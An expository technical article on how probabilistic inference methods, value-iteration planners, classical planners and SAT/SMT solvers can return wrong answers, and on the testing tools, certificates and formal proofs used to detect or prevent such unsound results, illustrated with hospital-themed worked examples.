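In **belief propagation**, each variable sends each neighbour a message based on the messages from its other neighbours. The method is exact when the network is a tree, because evidence can reach a variable by only one route. In a network with a loop, evidence can return to the variable where it started and be counted again.

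Suppose that three hospital wards, A, B and C, are each either infected or not, and all three are connected. For each pair of wards, the model gives nine times as much weight to the two being in the same state as to their differing. Infection and no infection are otherwise equally likely. A test on ward A favours infection by 4 to 1, and there is no other evidence. The exact probability that A is infected is 80%, since the connections by themselves favour neither state. Belief propagation proceeds as follows:

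1. A sends its odds of 4 to B and C. The connection is imperfect, so each receives weaker odds, (9 × 4 + 1)/(4 + 9), or about 2.8.
2. B passes this evidence to C, and C passes it to B. The odds weaken to about 2.2.
3. C sends A what it heard from B, and B sends A what it heard from C. Each message now has odds of about 1.9.
4. A treats the two messages as new evidence and multiplies them by its own odds of 4. The result is about 14 to 1, or 93%.

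A's stronger belief then goes round the loop again. The messages eventually settle, and the program reports 96%. All of the increase from 80% comes from one test.

**Variational methods** replace the exact posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. Suppose that patients nearly always receive two drugs together, so the data determine the drugs' combined effect well but leave each separate effect uncertain. If one drug does more, the other must do less. Let the posterior be a normal distribution in which each effect has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is −0.9. A common variational method works in three steps:

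1. It limits its choice to distributions in which the two effects are independent.
2. It measures the mismatch with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the usual version, this heavily penalises an approximation for giving probability to values that are very unlikely under the exact posterior.
3. It adjusts the approximation until the mismatch is as small as possible.

On a graph of the two effects, the exact posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge. An approximation that treats the effects as independent can't tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks to fit inside. It gives each effect a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 instead of 1, and a standard deviation of 0.44. The centre is right, but an interval the program reports as 95% contains only about 61% of the exact posterior probability.

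**Markov chain Monte Carlo** methods draw a long sequence of values and estimate each value's probability as its share of the draws. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the sampler proposes a new value at each step and accepts or rejects it. Suppose an infection is viral or bacterial with an exact posterior probability of 50% each, and the sampler proposes "viral" three times in four. The correct acceptance rule accounts for how probable each value is and how often the sampler proposes it. Here it accepts every proposed move to "bacterial" but only a third of the moves to "viral". The chance of switching is then 1/4 in both directions, so the sampler divides its time equally between the two values.

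If a programmer forgets to correct for uneven proposals, the sampler accepts every move, because both values are equally probable. It then switches to "viral" three times as readily as it switches away, so its estimate of the probability of "viral" is 75% instead of 50%. A longer run only brings the estimate closer to 75%. People often check that runs from different starting points agree, but here they would all agree on the wrong answer.

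The specification determines which of these errors are bugs. Belief propagation gives 96% for ward A even when the code is correct, because the algorithm is only approximate on graphs with loops. The narrow interval is also a known property of the variational method. The sampler has a bug, because its code does not follow the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Someone who sees only the wrong number can't tell whether a bug caused it. A longer run identifies only one harmless case, the random error of a correct sampler, which shrinks with computing time.

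### Two tests that use simulated data

Testers usually have no exact posterior to compare with. They can get around this by using the model to create artificial data, because they then know the parameter values that produced the data. Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, introduced a test that simulates parameters and data together in two ways:

1. For the first list, draw parameters from the prior (the distribution before any data), then draw data from the model with those parameters. Repeat this many times, independently.
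2. For the second list, start with one such pair. Use the sampler under test to update the parameters given the data, then draw new data given the updated parameters. Repeat many times.
3. Compare averages from the two lists, such as the mean of a parameter or of its square, allowing for random variation.

A correct sampler leaves the joint distribution of parameters and data unchanged, so the lists should agree. If the prior gives viral and bacterial infections 50% each, "viral" makes up half of the first list, but with the faulty sampler described above it makes up three quarters of the second. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles. He warned that mistakes in the mathematics or the code can produce results that look reasonable.

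Cook, Gelman and Rubin developed another method in 2006, when Geweke's was the only published article they knew of on the subject. Their procedure caused trouble in practice. One later user describes in a blog post, *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), how it gave bad results even on models that he and his colleagues knew worked. They replaced it with simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out:

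1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Run the inference procedure on the dataset and take, say, 99 independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat with new true values and plot the ranks.

If the procedure is correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same posterior given the simulated data, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places and the plot is flat. If the reported posteriors are too narrow, as in the variational example, the true value too often falls below or above nearly all the draws, and the plot rises at both ends. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and those that are consistently too high or too low produce a slope.

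Some serious faults leave the plot of ranks flat. Suppose a program ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so its rank among the draws is equally likely to take any value. Geweke's test also misses this fault if the tester compares only averages of the parameters. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák et al., 2022) examines how the choice of quantity to rank affects which faults the method can detect. One remedy is to rank parameter values by how probable they make the simulated data. The true value usually makes the data more probable than a draw from the prior does, so the ranks are no longer uniform.

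Neither test can show that the model describes the world, because all the data come from the model. Both also miss a mistake shared by the simulator and the inference code. For example, if both programs use a line that enters a standard deviation where the model calls for a variance, the simulated data will match the mistaken inference. Geweke's test checks only whether the sampler's updates preserve the right distribution, so a sampler that passes may still be too slow to reach that distribution in a practical run.

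The tests also average over the prior, so a procedure that fails on one dataset in a thousand can easily pass, and the user's dataset may be the one that fails. But *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that this averaging is necessary, because correct Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value. A single simulation proves little, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. Repeating the inference is slow. If one analysis takes ten minutes, a thousand take about a week on one machine.

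### Bugs in probabilistic programming systems

Many people who use these methods don't write the inference code themselves. In a probabilistic programming system, the user describes a model and the system supplies the procedure. Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, studied three such systems, Stan, Pyro and Edward. They first searched the projects' histories for past bugs and found 118 fixes that concerned probabilistic inference:

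| Kind of bug | Past fixes | New bugs found by ProbFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or accuracy | 35 | 5 |
| Data dimensions or boundary values | 38 | 54 |
| Numerical | 19 | 3 |
| Programming language or translation | 26 | 5 |
| Total | 118 | 67 |

Accuracy bugs are the clearest cases of unsound inference because they produce plausible but wrong results. For example, a past bug in Pyro counted the values of certain variables twice. Boundary bugs more often cause a crash or a NaN ("not a number") output, so the user can see that something went wrong.

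The researchers then built ProbFuzz, a program that generates test models. A developer writes a template with gaps, for example a straight-line relationship between x and y with unspecified distributions. ProbFuzz fills the gaps with compatible distributions and numbers, generates data, translates the model into each system's language and runs it. It checks for crashes, invalid numbers and unusually slow runs. It also uses differential testing, comparing the systems' answers with one another or with a known result. For two estimates a and b of a mean, it calculates |a − b|/(|a| + |b|), and the researchers inspected a sample of the programs where this value exceeded 0.1.

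Researchers tested Pyro, Edward and Stan with 1,000 programs per system from each of four templates, and found 67 previously unknown bugs: 45 in Pyro, 16 in Edward and six in Stan. Developers accepted 51 and rejected eight. Seven were still pending, and one had already been fixed. These figures don't measure how often the systems give wrong answers, because the researchers mostly counted places in the code that needed a fix. Thirty of the accepted bugs were in a single set of changes to PyTorch, the software underneath Pyro. The templates also covered only simple models. Accuracy bugs are hard to confirm, which may partly explain their low number.

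In one test, ProbFuzz generated data in which every y was seven times x, so the estimated slope should have been about 7. Edward, Pyro and an older system called BUGS all gave 7, while Stan gave a value close to 1. The program had not declared that one quantity in the model had to be between 0 and 1, so Stan's sampler tried values outside those limits, where the probability was undefined, and failed to converge on the right answer. Declaring the limits fixed the result.

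Stan had printed warnings, and its developers advise users to declare such limits. The fault is in the translation of the model into Stan's language if the specification requires the declaration, but in Stan's inference if the specification is the mathematical model. In either case, a user who didn't already know the answer could have accepted the slope of 1, especially since Stan often gives correct results after similar warnings.

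Random variation makes testing harder still. According to the abstract of a 2018 talk at POPL, a programming languages conference, a correct implementation may produce unexpected output on a particular set of runs, while an incorrect one may produce the expected output. Developers who find a suspicious result also have to work out which part of the program caused it. Dutta, Zhang and colleagues (2019) addressed this with Storm, a tool that reduces a bug-revealing program to a smaller one that still exposes the bug. *Randomness-Aware Testing of Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Dutta, 2023) extended this work to machine learning more widely.

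### Proofs of inference algorithms

A proof can cover models that no tester would think to generate. *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference* (Ścibior et al., 2018) divides inference algorithms into small transformations of a probabilistic program and proves that each transformation preserves the distribution the program defines. Any algorithm built from these transformations therefore preserves it too. Soundness proofs for deduction work the same way, by showing that each step preserves truth.

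*Trace Types and Denotational Semantics for Sound Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Languages* (Lew et al., 2020) deals with systems that let users customise the inference procedure. In such a system, a user could write a sampler that proposes only positive values for a drug's effect, even though the model also allows negative ones. The program would run normally but never consider negative effects. Lew and colleagues designed a type system that tracks which random choices a program can make and what values they can take, so it can reject this kind of mismatch before the program runs.

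These proofs apply to mathematical descriptions of algorithms that use exact real numbers. An implementation rounds numbers and may contain coding errors. Proofs about samplers also often concern the result of an unlimited run, so a correct sampler can still give a poor answer if the user stops it too soon.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts simulation-based calibration to test an inference procedure on the dataset the user actually has. The tester draws "true" parameter values from the posterior for the observed data, rather than from the prior, and uses them to simulate further data. The procedure then analyses the observed and simulated data together, and the tester ranks each true value among the resulting draws. This concentrates the test on parameter values that are plausible for the user's problem. However, because the true values come from the procedure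 under test, the test checks whether the procedure's answers are consistent with one another, not whether they match an independent posterior.

Säilynoja and colleagues demonstrate the method on three models, including one from neuroscience in which a neural network approximates the posterior. Such a network learns from simulated examples to produce a posterior directly from data. It has no acceptance rule that could be proved correct, and its accuracy can vary from one dataset to another.

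## Planning and computing the value of actions

A system with the right probabilities still has to choose an action. A planning program does this by calculating where each available action is likely to lead. When outcomes are uncertain, it usually improves an estimate in small steps, and the stopping rule in several widely used programs can end the calculation while the estimate is still far from the correct answer.

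### Value iteration and its stopping rule

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choices with uncertain outcomes. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and, for every action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) that it leads from state s to state s′. If the aim is to reach a goal state, the value of a state is the probability of ever reaching the goal from there when the best action is chosen at every step.

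The standard method, value iteration, starts by giving the goal a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. It then repeatedly updates every state except the goal:

vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) × vₖ(s′)

To update a state, the program averages the values of the possible next states for each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the highest average. After k updates, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The values never fall and they approach the true values, but they may never reach them exactly, so the program needs a stopping rule. Usually, it stops once an update changes no value by more than a small threshold ε.

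Suppose a hospital robot is waiting for a lift so that it can deliver a parcel. Each second, the lift arrives with probability 0.0005, breaks down for good with probability 0.0005, and otherwise nothing happens. Arrival and breakdown are equally likely and one of them must happen eventually, so the true probability of delivery is 0.5. With ε = 0.001, value iteration proceeds as follows:

1. The waiting state starts with a value of 0.
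2. The first update gives 0.0005 × 1 + 0.0005 × 0 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0005.
3. The value has changed by 0.0005, which is less than 0.001, so the program stops and reports 0.0005.

The robot could also take a ramp, a separate plan that succeeds with probability 0.3. A planner that compares 0.0005 with 0.3 will choose the ramp and reduce the chance of delivery from 50% to 30%, even though every number in the model is exact.

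A smaller threshold helps, but the error stays far larger than the threshold:

| Threshold ε | Updates before stopping | Reported value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 |
| 0.0001 | 1,610 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.00001 | 3,912 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 0.000001 | 6,213 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

Each update closes one thousandth of the remaining gap, so the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. The planner rejects the better plan at any threshold above about 0.0002. The stopping rule fails because a small change can mean either that the answer is close or that progress is slow. Hartmanns and Kaminski write in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) that the threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

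The number is still a correct lower bound, because the robot has at least a 0.05% chance of delivering the parcel. Reporting it as the value is unsound. This matters most when the "goal" is something to avoid, such as a collision, because the program then understates the danger.

Some planning problems have a safe version of the rule. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ below 1, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. With γ = 0.9 this is nine times, so the program can divide its threshold by nine. But *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) points out that such discounting makes little sense for the probability of a failure, and that people who want a running time or energy use usually need the undiscounted figure. In the lift example, the 0.999 chance that nothing happens has the same effect as a discount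 factor, but a large model usually has no single probability that gives the safe threshold.

### The problem in real programs

Much of the evidence comes from probabilistic model checkers, which calculate the best-case or worst-case probability that a system reaches some state. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, tested one of the most widely used, PRISM, on a process that starts in the middle of a chain, with success ten steps away on one side and failure ten steps away on the other. After the first step, each coin toss either moves the process one step further out or returns it to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of success is 0.5. With a stopping threshold of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten updates and reported 0.000977, the chance of ten favourable tosses in a row. A second stopping rule, which measures the change relative to the value,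 gave 0.198 after 780 updates. PRISM reported that the calculation had converged and gave no warning.

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found a smaller error at a much stricter setting. With a threshold of one millionth, both PRISM and another model checker, Storm, returned 0.7248 where the correct answer was 0.75. Quatmann and Katoen define the task as finding a number within ε of the true value, and the error was about 25,000 times larger than that definition allows. Both programs met the weaker requirement of a small change in the last iteration, but few users would want only that.

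These examples are small, and their designers chose them to expose the fault. Baier and colleagues looked for the problem in PRISM's benchmark collection, which has 294 combinations of a model and a question. They compared each result with an exact answer where they had one, and otherwise with a sound method's answer. With the threshold at one millionth, 67 results (23%) missed that precision. Only two were off by more than a thousandth, and none by more than a hundredth. In the worst case, the expected number of steps in a protocol was 3,267, and PRISM gave 3,266.9987, or 3,262.69 with the relative rule. An error of this size would rarely change a decision.

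However, Baier and colleagues separately studied a simplified model of an error handler that had not been built as a counterexample. Value iteration gave a probability of 0.3286, while the sound method gave 0.6871. The benchmarks are not a random sample of the models people use, so the 23% does not measure how often such programs are wrong in practice. That figure does help explain why the rule survived. Hartmanns and Kaminski say the rule is still used because value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies.

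According to Baier and colleagues, Wimmer and colleagues named the stopping rule as a possible source of error in 2008 but offered no solution. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that until a few years earlier no stopping rule with a guarantee was known even for the probability of reaching a goal. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) shows that a rule conjectured in earlier literature to work for average rewards can fail, giving a model that satisfies it by the third update for every ε. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) replaces the fixed threshold with one that can vary with the state, the discount factor and the number of updates, and sets out conditions under which the program is certain to stop.

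### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs the same update from two starting points. One set of values starts at 0 and rises, while the other starts at 1 (except in states that cannot reach the goal) and falls. The true value always lies between them, so the program can safely stop when the gap is small enough.

For the robot waiting at the lift, the gap after k updates is 0.999ᵏ. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 6,905 updates, whereas the usual rule stopped after one. Choosing between waiting and the ramp doesn't require that much precision. After 916 updates the lower value passes 0.3, which is enough to establish that waiting is better.

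On the coin-tossing chain, interval iteration took 10,548 updates and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Haddad and Monmege also proved an upper limit on the number of updates. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and suppose that every state has a route of at most I steps to a final outcome, whatever actions the system takes. The process then has a chance of at least ηᴵ of finishing within any I steps, so every I updates multiply the width of the interval by at most 1 − ηᴵ. For the chain, where η is 0.5 and I is 10, the limit is about 70,700 updates, nearly seven times the number it took.

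The method needs one preparatory step. Suppose the robot can move freely between rooms A and B, and that room A also has a door that leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The true value of both rooms is 0.5. Starting from 1, the upper calculation goes wrong:

1. For room A, the best action appears to be moving to B, which has a value of 1, so A keeps its value of 1.
2. For room B, the only action is moving to A, which also has a value of 1, so B keeps its value of 1.
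3. Every later update gives the same result.

Each room's high value depends on the other's, although walking between them never reaches the goal. Any shared value between 0.5 and 1 satisfies the update equations, and Haddad and Monmege note that a theorem in an earlier reference work was wrong on this point. A group of states like A and B, in which the system can choose to remain forever, is called an end component. Interval iteration would run forever here, so it is incomplete, but a program that reported the upper value would be unsound.

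The solution is to merge the two rooms into one state and keep only the actions that lead out. The door is then the only action, and the upper value falls to 0.5 at the next update. If the program instead calculates the lowest probability of reaching a state, such as an accident, it can simply assign 0 to every state in the end component, because the system can avoid the accident by staying there.

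Expected costs bring another difficulty because, unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 1, they have no natural upper limit. Baier and colleagues found a way to calculate a safe starting value from the structure of the model. These values were often too high by several orders of magnitude, but this affected the number of updates less than one might expect. The researchers judged the overhead of interval iteration on the benchmarks to be modest, although one calculation went from 5 updates to 159.

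### Faster sound methods

Sound value iteration, introduced by Quatmann and Katoen, needs no starting ceiling. For each undecided state, it records two numbers after k steps: x, the probability that the process has already reached the goal, and y, the probability that the outcome is still open. Consider the undecided state with the highest true value, u. From there, the process either reaches the goal within k steps or is still in some undecided state, whose value can't exceed u. Therefore

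u ≤ x + y × u, and so u ≤ x/(1 − y)

The largest such ratio among the undecided states is an upper limit for all of them, and the smallest is a lower limit by the same reasoning. For the robot at the lift, one update gives x = 0.0005 and y = 0.999, so the ratio is 0.0005/0.001 = 0.5. Since there is only one undecided state, the upper and lower limits agree, and the program already has the exact answer.

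In Quatmann and Katoen's small example with the answer 0.75, interval iteration needed roughly 300,000 updates, while sound value iteration solved a similar chain without choices in three updates. The saving is smaller on realistic models. They tested 130 combinations of a model and a question and found sound value iteration about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

The method is harder to get right when there are choices between actions, because the ratio describes the actions chosen so far and a different choice might do better in the long run. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the ratio alone would have set an upper limit of 0.29 after two updates, although the true value was 0.5. Their algorithm prevents this by tracking how low the limit can go before another action could become the better one. The method originally required the program to merge end components first.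 *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extended it to models with unmerged end components.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration adds a test to ordinary value iteration. The program iterates until the usual stopping rule is met, guesses an upper value slightly above the result, and applies one more update to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper limit. For the lift, a guess of 0.0015 rises to 0.0020, so the program rejects it and continues with a smaller threshold. A guess of 0.51 falls to 0.50999, which confirms it. The test works without merging end components. Hard models may need many attempts, but where the ordinary result was already good, the program can confirm it with little extra computation.

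### Rounding and proved-correct solvers

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but fast programs use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. If the computer rounds a lower limit up, the limit may exceed the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) describes an efficient solution that Hartmanns published in 2022. Modern processors let a program choose the direction of rounding, so it can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This may widen the interval, but the true value stays inside it.

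The sound methods have also had mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail, which causes trouble on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also found that the model checker mcsta's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards never reaches an answer for some inputs. The first fault is in the written algorithm and the second is in the code, so a proof has to cover both.

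Kohlen and colleagues wrote such a proof for interval iteration on probabilities. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs through a small kernel with the final say on whether a proof is valid. They proceeded in stages:

1. They proved that interval iteration with exact real numbers gives correct upper and lower limits and that the limits converge.
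2. They replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers rounded in the safe direction, and proved that the limits remain correct.
3. They replaced the mathematical description of the model with the data structures that mcsta uses, and again proved that the result was unaffected.
4. They generated low-level code (in LLVM, a language that compilers use internally) and combined the proofs into one theorem about that code.

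The theorem guarantees that the true probability lies between the two numbers the program returns, but rounding can stop those numbers from converging, so they may be far apart. A user can see when the interval is wide and will not mistake it for a precise answer.

Programs proved correct have often been too slow for practical use. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz earlier verified solvers for discounted problems, but these used unlimited-precision arithmetic and could not compete with ordinary programs. Kohlen and colleagues compared their new verified code with two unverified versions of interval iteration on 49 benchmark problems, with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as both, and on every problem it brought the upper and lower limits to within one millionth of each other. It used on average 20% more memory than one unverified version and almost the same amount as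 the other.

The proof did not yet cover the parts of mcsta that read the model and merge end components, or a short piece of code that converts the probabilities. If any of these passes on the wrong model, the verified code will return correct limits for that model. Kohlen and colleagues still describe value iteration, the older method, as the most-used algorithm in the field.

It would take less work to leave the solver unverified and prove a small checker correct instead. The checker could apply one more update to the final limits and confirm that the lower limits don't fall and the upper ones don't rise. But Kohlen and colleagues explain that the checker would also need evidence that the solver had merged the end components properly, since the limits might otherwise surround a false solution like the one for rooms A and B.

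### When a planner reports that no plan exists

Classical planners work on problems in which every action has a certain outcome. The user describes the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If it returns one, a separate program called a validator, such as VAL, can replay it:

1. Begin with the starting state.
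2. Check that the conditions of the next action hold. If they don't, reject the plan.
3. Change the state according to the action's effects, and repeat step 2 until no actions are left.
4. Accept the plan if the final state satisfies the goal.

A validator checks a plan in one pass. An error in the planner's search can't make a bad plan pass this check, but an error in the validator can. The risk is greater when actions take time and overlap, because even the definition of a valid plan is then complicated. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) defines validity exactly for such plans and presents a validator proved correct in Isabelle/HOL.

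When a planner reports that no plan exists, a validator has no plan to replay. The report may be false if the planner discarded even one state it should have explored. A hospital might then cancel a delivery that was possible.

To make this kind of answer checkable, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates of unsolvability for classical planning in 2017. One way to build such a certificate is to use an invariant, a statement that remains true whatever the system does. Suppose a robot must enter the pharmacy, the door opens only to a robot with a badge, and the only badge is inside. The invariant is "the robot is outside the pharmacy and has no badge". A checker has to confirm three points:

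- The statement is true at the start.
- No action can make it false. The robot can't enter without a badge, and it can't pick up the badge without entering.
- The statement is false whenever the goal is true.

Together these prove that no plan exists, however many other rooms, robots and parcels the problem contains. The checker goes through the list of actions once and does not need to search the states.

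The same idea can show that a plan has the lowest possible cost. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses invariants that describe the state together with the cost so far. Suppose the goal is three rooms away and each move costs 1. The invariant is that the cost so far plus the remaining distance is at least 3. The sum starts at 3, and each move adds 1 to the cost and reduces the distance by at most 1, so the sum never falls below 3. At the goal the distance is 0, so the cost is at least 3. If the planner has found a plan that costs 3, the certificate and the plan together prove that no plan costs less.

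Not every problem has such a short invariant. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that in the worst case a certificate can be exponentially longer than the problem, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false. They add that the certificates of Eriksson and colleagues can be short for large classes of classical planning problems.

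Wang and Abdulaziz address planning with actions that take time. The best existing planners for such problems would need substantial changes to produce short certificates, so they instead translate the problem into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, so that a model checker can examine it. A certificate about the automata applies to the planning problem only if the translation is correct, so their formal proof covers the translation as well.

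Problems that mix discrete actions with continuous quantities, such as a battery's charge, are harder still. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that these problems are undecidable in general, which means no program can settle every case. It also points out that a certificate can prove a problem has no solution without helping a person understand why. In the pharmacy example, the hospital would want to know that the badge is in the wrong place.

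Another approach is to prove the planner itself correct. Some planners turn the question "is there a plan of at most 20 steps?" into a logical formula and pass it to a solver. If the translation excludes a valid plan, the planner can wrongly report that none exists, even if the solver is sound. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) uses Isabelle/HOL to verify this kind of planning. With a correct translation, every plan of the permitted length corresponds to a solution of the formula, so a report that no plan exists is as reliable as the solver's finding that the formula is unsatisfiable.

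## Logic solvers that wrongly answer "no solution"

A planner that turns its problem into a logical formula depends on the solver that receives the formula. The simplest kind, a SAT solver (short for "satisfiability"), takes a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles statements about numbers, text and other data, such as "the shift starts before 7". Both kinds return "satisfiable", usually with values that make the formula true, or "unsatisfiable", or "unknown" if they stop without deciding.

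Users often hope for the answer "unsatisfiable", as the hospital does when it checks its access policy for a way in. A scheduler who wants to show that a ward needs 18 nurses asks for a valid rota with 17, and an engineer who wants to verify a program asks for an input that makes it fail. *PrediPrune* (2025) gives an example from a tool that replaces pieces of code with faster ones. The tool has the solver look for a number x for which x × 2 differs from x shifted one binary place to the left. If none exists, it can use the shift instead of the multiplication. Chip designers use the same method, and in *EquivFusion* (2026) "unsatisfiable" means that a circuit matches its specification for every input.

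*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) calls a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer a critical bug, because it can make a program verifier pass incorrect code and gives the user no solution to check.

### One query through a solver

Suppose a hospital wants to confirm that no outsider can open patient records at 22:00 or later. All times are whole hours. Let h be the hour of the attempt and p the hour at which reception issued a visitor's pass. The hospital asks the solver to satisfy four conditions together:

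1. The outsider uses a contractor's badge or a visitor's pass.
2. If the outsider uses a badge, then h ≤ 18, because badges stop working after 18:00.
3. If the outsider uses a pass, then p ≤ 14 and not (h − p > 8), because reception issues no passes after 14:00 and a pass expires once it is more than eight hours old.
4. h ≥ 22.

The only way in is to collect a pass at 14:00 and use it at 22:00. The policy therefore has a gap, and the correct answer is "satisfiable".

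According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), an SMT solver typically has two main parts, a Boolean solver for the "and", "or" and "not" structure and a theory solver for a subject such as arithmetic. Before either starts, the solver usually simplifies the formula. The hospital's query goes through three stages:

1. **Rewriting.** The solver replaces "not (h − p > 8)" with "h − p ≤ 8". A faulty rule that produced "h − p < 8" would remove the only solution.
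2. **Search.** The Boolean solver treats each inequality as a plain true-or-false variable and first tries the badge. This requires both h ≤ 18 and h ≥ 22, and the theory solver reports that they conflict. The Boolean solver records that the badge is impossible and tries the pass. If a bug made it rule out the pass as well, it would have nothing left to try.
3. **Theory reasoning.** The theory solver now receives p ≤ 14, h − p ≤ 8 and h ≥ 22. It adds the first two to get h ≤ 22, so h must be 22 and p must be 14. A faulty check that treated equal upper and lower limits as a contradiction would reject this solution.

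Any one of these errors would produce the answer "unsatisfiable", and the hospital would conclude that its records were safe.

### Three real bugs

In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) found hundreds of bugs in two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4. They reduced each formula that exposed a bug to a few lines.

One bug was in how Z3 rewrote XNOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. XNOR is the opposite of XOR, so a solver can correctly replace "a XNOR b" with "not (a XOR b)". Z3 applied the same rule to three bits and replaced their XNOR with "not (a XOR b XOR c)". But the XNOR of three bits means (a XNOR b) XNOR c, whose two negations cancel out to leave a XOR b XOR c. Z3's result was therefore wrong for every combination of bits. For example, three 1s should give 1, but Z3's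 version gives 0. The test formula stated that the three-argument XNOR equals the nested one, which is true by definition. Z3 turned this into a claim that a value equals its own opposite, and answered "unsatisfiable". The developers fixed the bug by breaking longer XNORs into pairs.

CVC4 wrongly reported "no solution" for a formula that contained the square root of x and required x to be negative. It replaced the square root with "a number y such that y × y = x". No real number fits when x is negative, so CVC4 found a contradiction. But in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, every expression has a value and the square root of a negative number can be anything, so the formula is satisfiable. The replacement is therefore unsound in SMT-LIB, though it would be reasonable under a specification that banned square roots of negative numbers.

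The third bug was in CVC4's reasoning about text. The formula required two pieces of text, x and y, such that x contains y and a search for y in x, starting at position 1, finds it at a position equal to the length of x. Positions count from 0, so the search skips the first character. One solution is a single letter for x and empty text for y, since empty text occurs everywhere, including at the end. CVC4 excluded this case because it used an incorrect rule about the range of possible positions. The fix changed three characters of code.

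### Testing without an answer key

A tester can easily generate millions of random formulas, but usually doesn't know which are satisfiable. A second solver could supply the answers, but it may have bugs too. Testers have three main ways around this.

They can **build formulas with a known answer**. The tool STORM, by Mansur and colleagues (no relation to the model checker Storm), does this in four steps:

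1. Take an existing formula and choose values for its variables, say x = 3 and y = 5.
2. Split the formula into parts and work out whether each is true for those values. Here "x + y = 8" is true and "x > y" is false.
3. Combine the parts into larger ones with "and" and "not", keeping track of which are true.
4. Pick some parts at random, negate any that are false, and require all of them together.

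The resulting formula might be "x + y = 8 and not (x > y)". The chosen values satisfy it, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. STORM can't detect solvers that wrongly answer "satisfiable", because every formula it produces is satisfiable.

In **metamorphic testing**, the tester changes a formula in a way that must leave its answer the same. Let A stand for "Ana is on shift" and B for "Ben is on shift", and start with this formula:

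`A and not B`

Now add a condition that Ben is never on shift without Ana:

`A and not B and not (not A and B)`

The first formula is true only when Ana is on shift and Ben is not, and the added condition is also true then. The two formulas hold in the same situations, so a solver must give the same answer for both, and the tester doesn't need to know what that answer is. This pair comes from a bug that Mansur and colleagues found in one of Z3's optional simplification procedures, which wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" for the longer formula but not for the shorter one.

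The same approach works for engines that return a list of results, such as those for the rule language Datalog. If a program contains no negation, an extra condition in a rule can remove results but never add any. A tester can therefore add a condition and rerun the program, and any new result proves that the engine made an error in one of the runs.

**Differential testing** here compares several solvers' answers to the same formula. It is more conclusive than for ontology reasoners. If one solver answers "satisfiable" and another "unsatisfiable", the tester can substitute the first solver's values into the formula. If they make the formula true, the second solver is wrong. The method needs at least two solvers that support the feature under test.

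### What the campaigns found

Winterer, Zhang and Su tried two of these approaches. Their first method, semantic fusion, joins pairs of formulas so that the answer for the combination is known in advance. Their second, in a tool called OpFuzz, replaces one operator with another that accepts the same kind of data, for example "=" with "<". This can change the answer, so OpFuzz compares Z3's result with CVC4's. The tool has only 212 lines of code. The researchers ran it from September 2019 to September 2020 and reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819. Most were crashes, but 184 were soundness bugs, in which a solver gave the wrong answer. Of the confirmed bugs, 489 appeared under the solvers' default settings.

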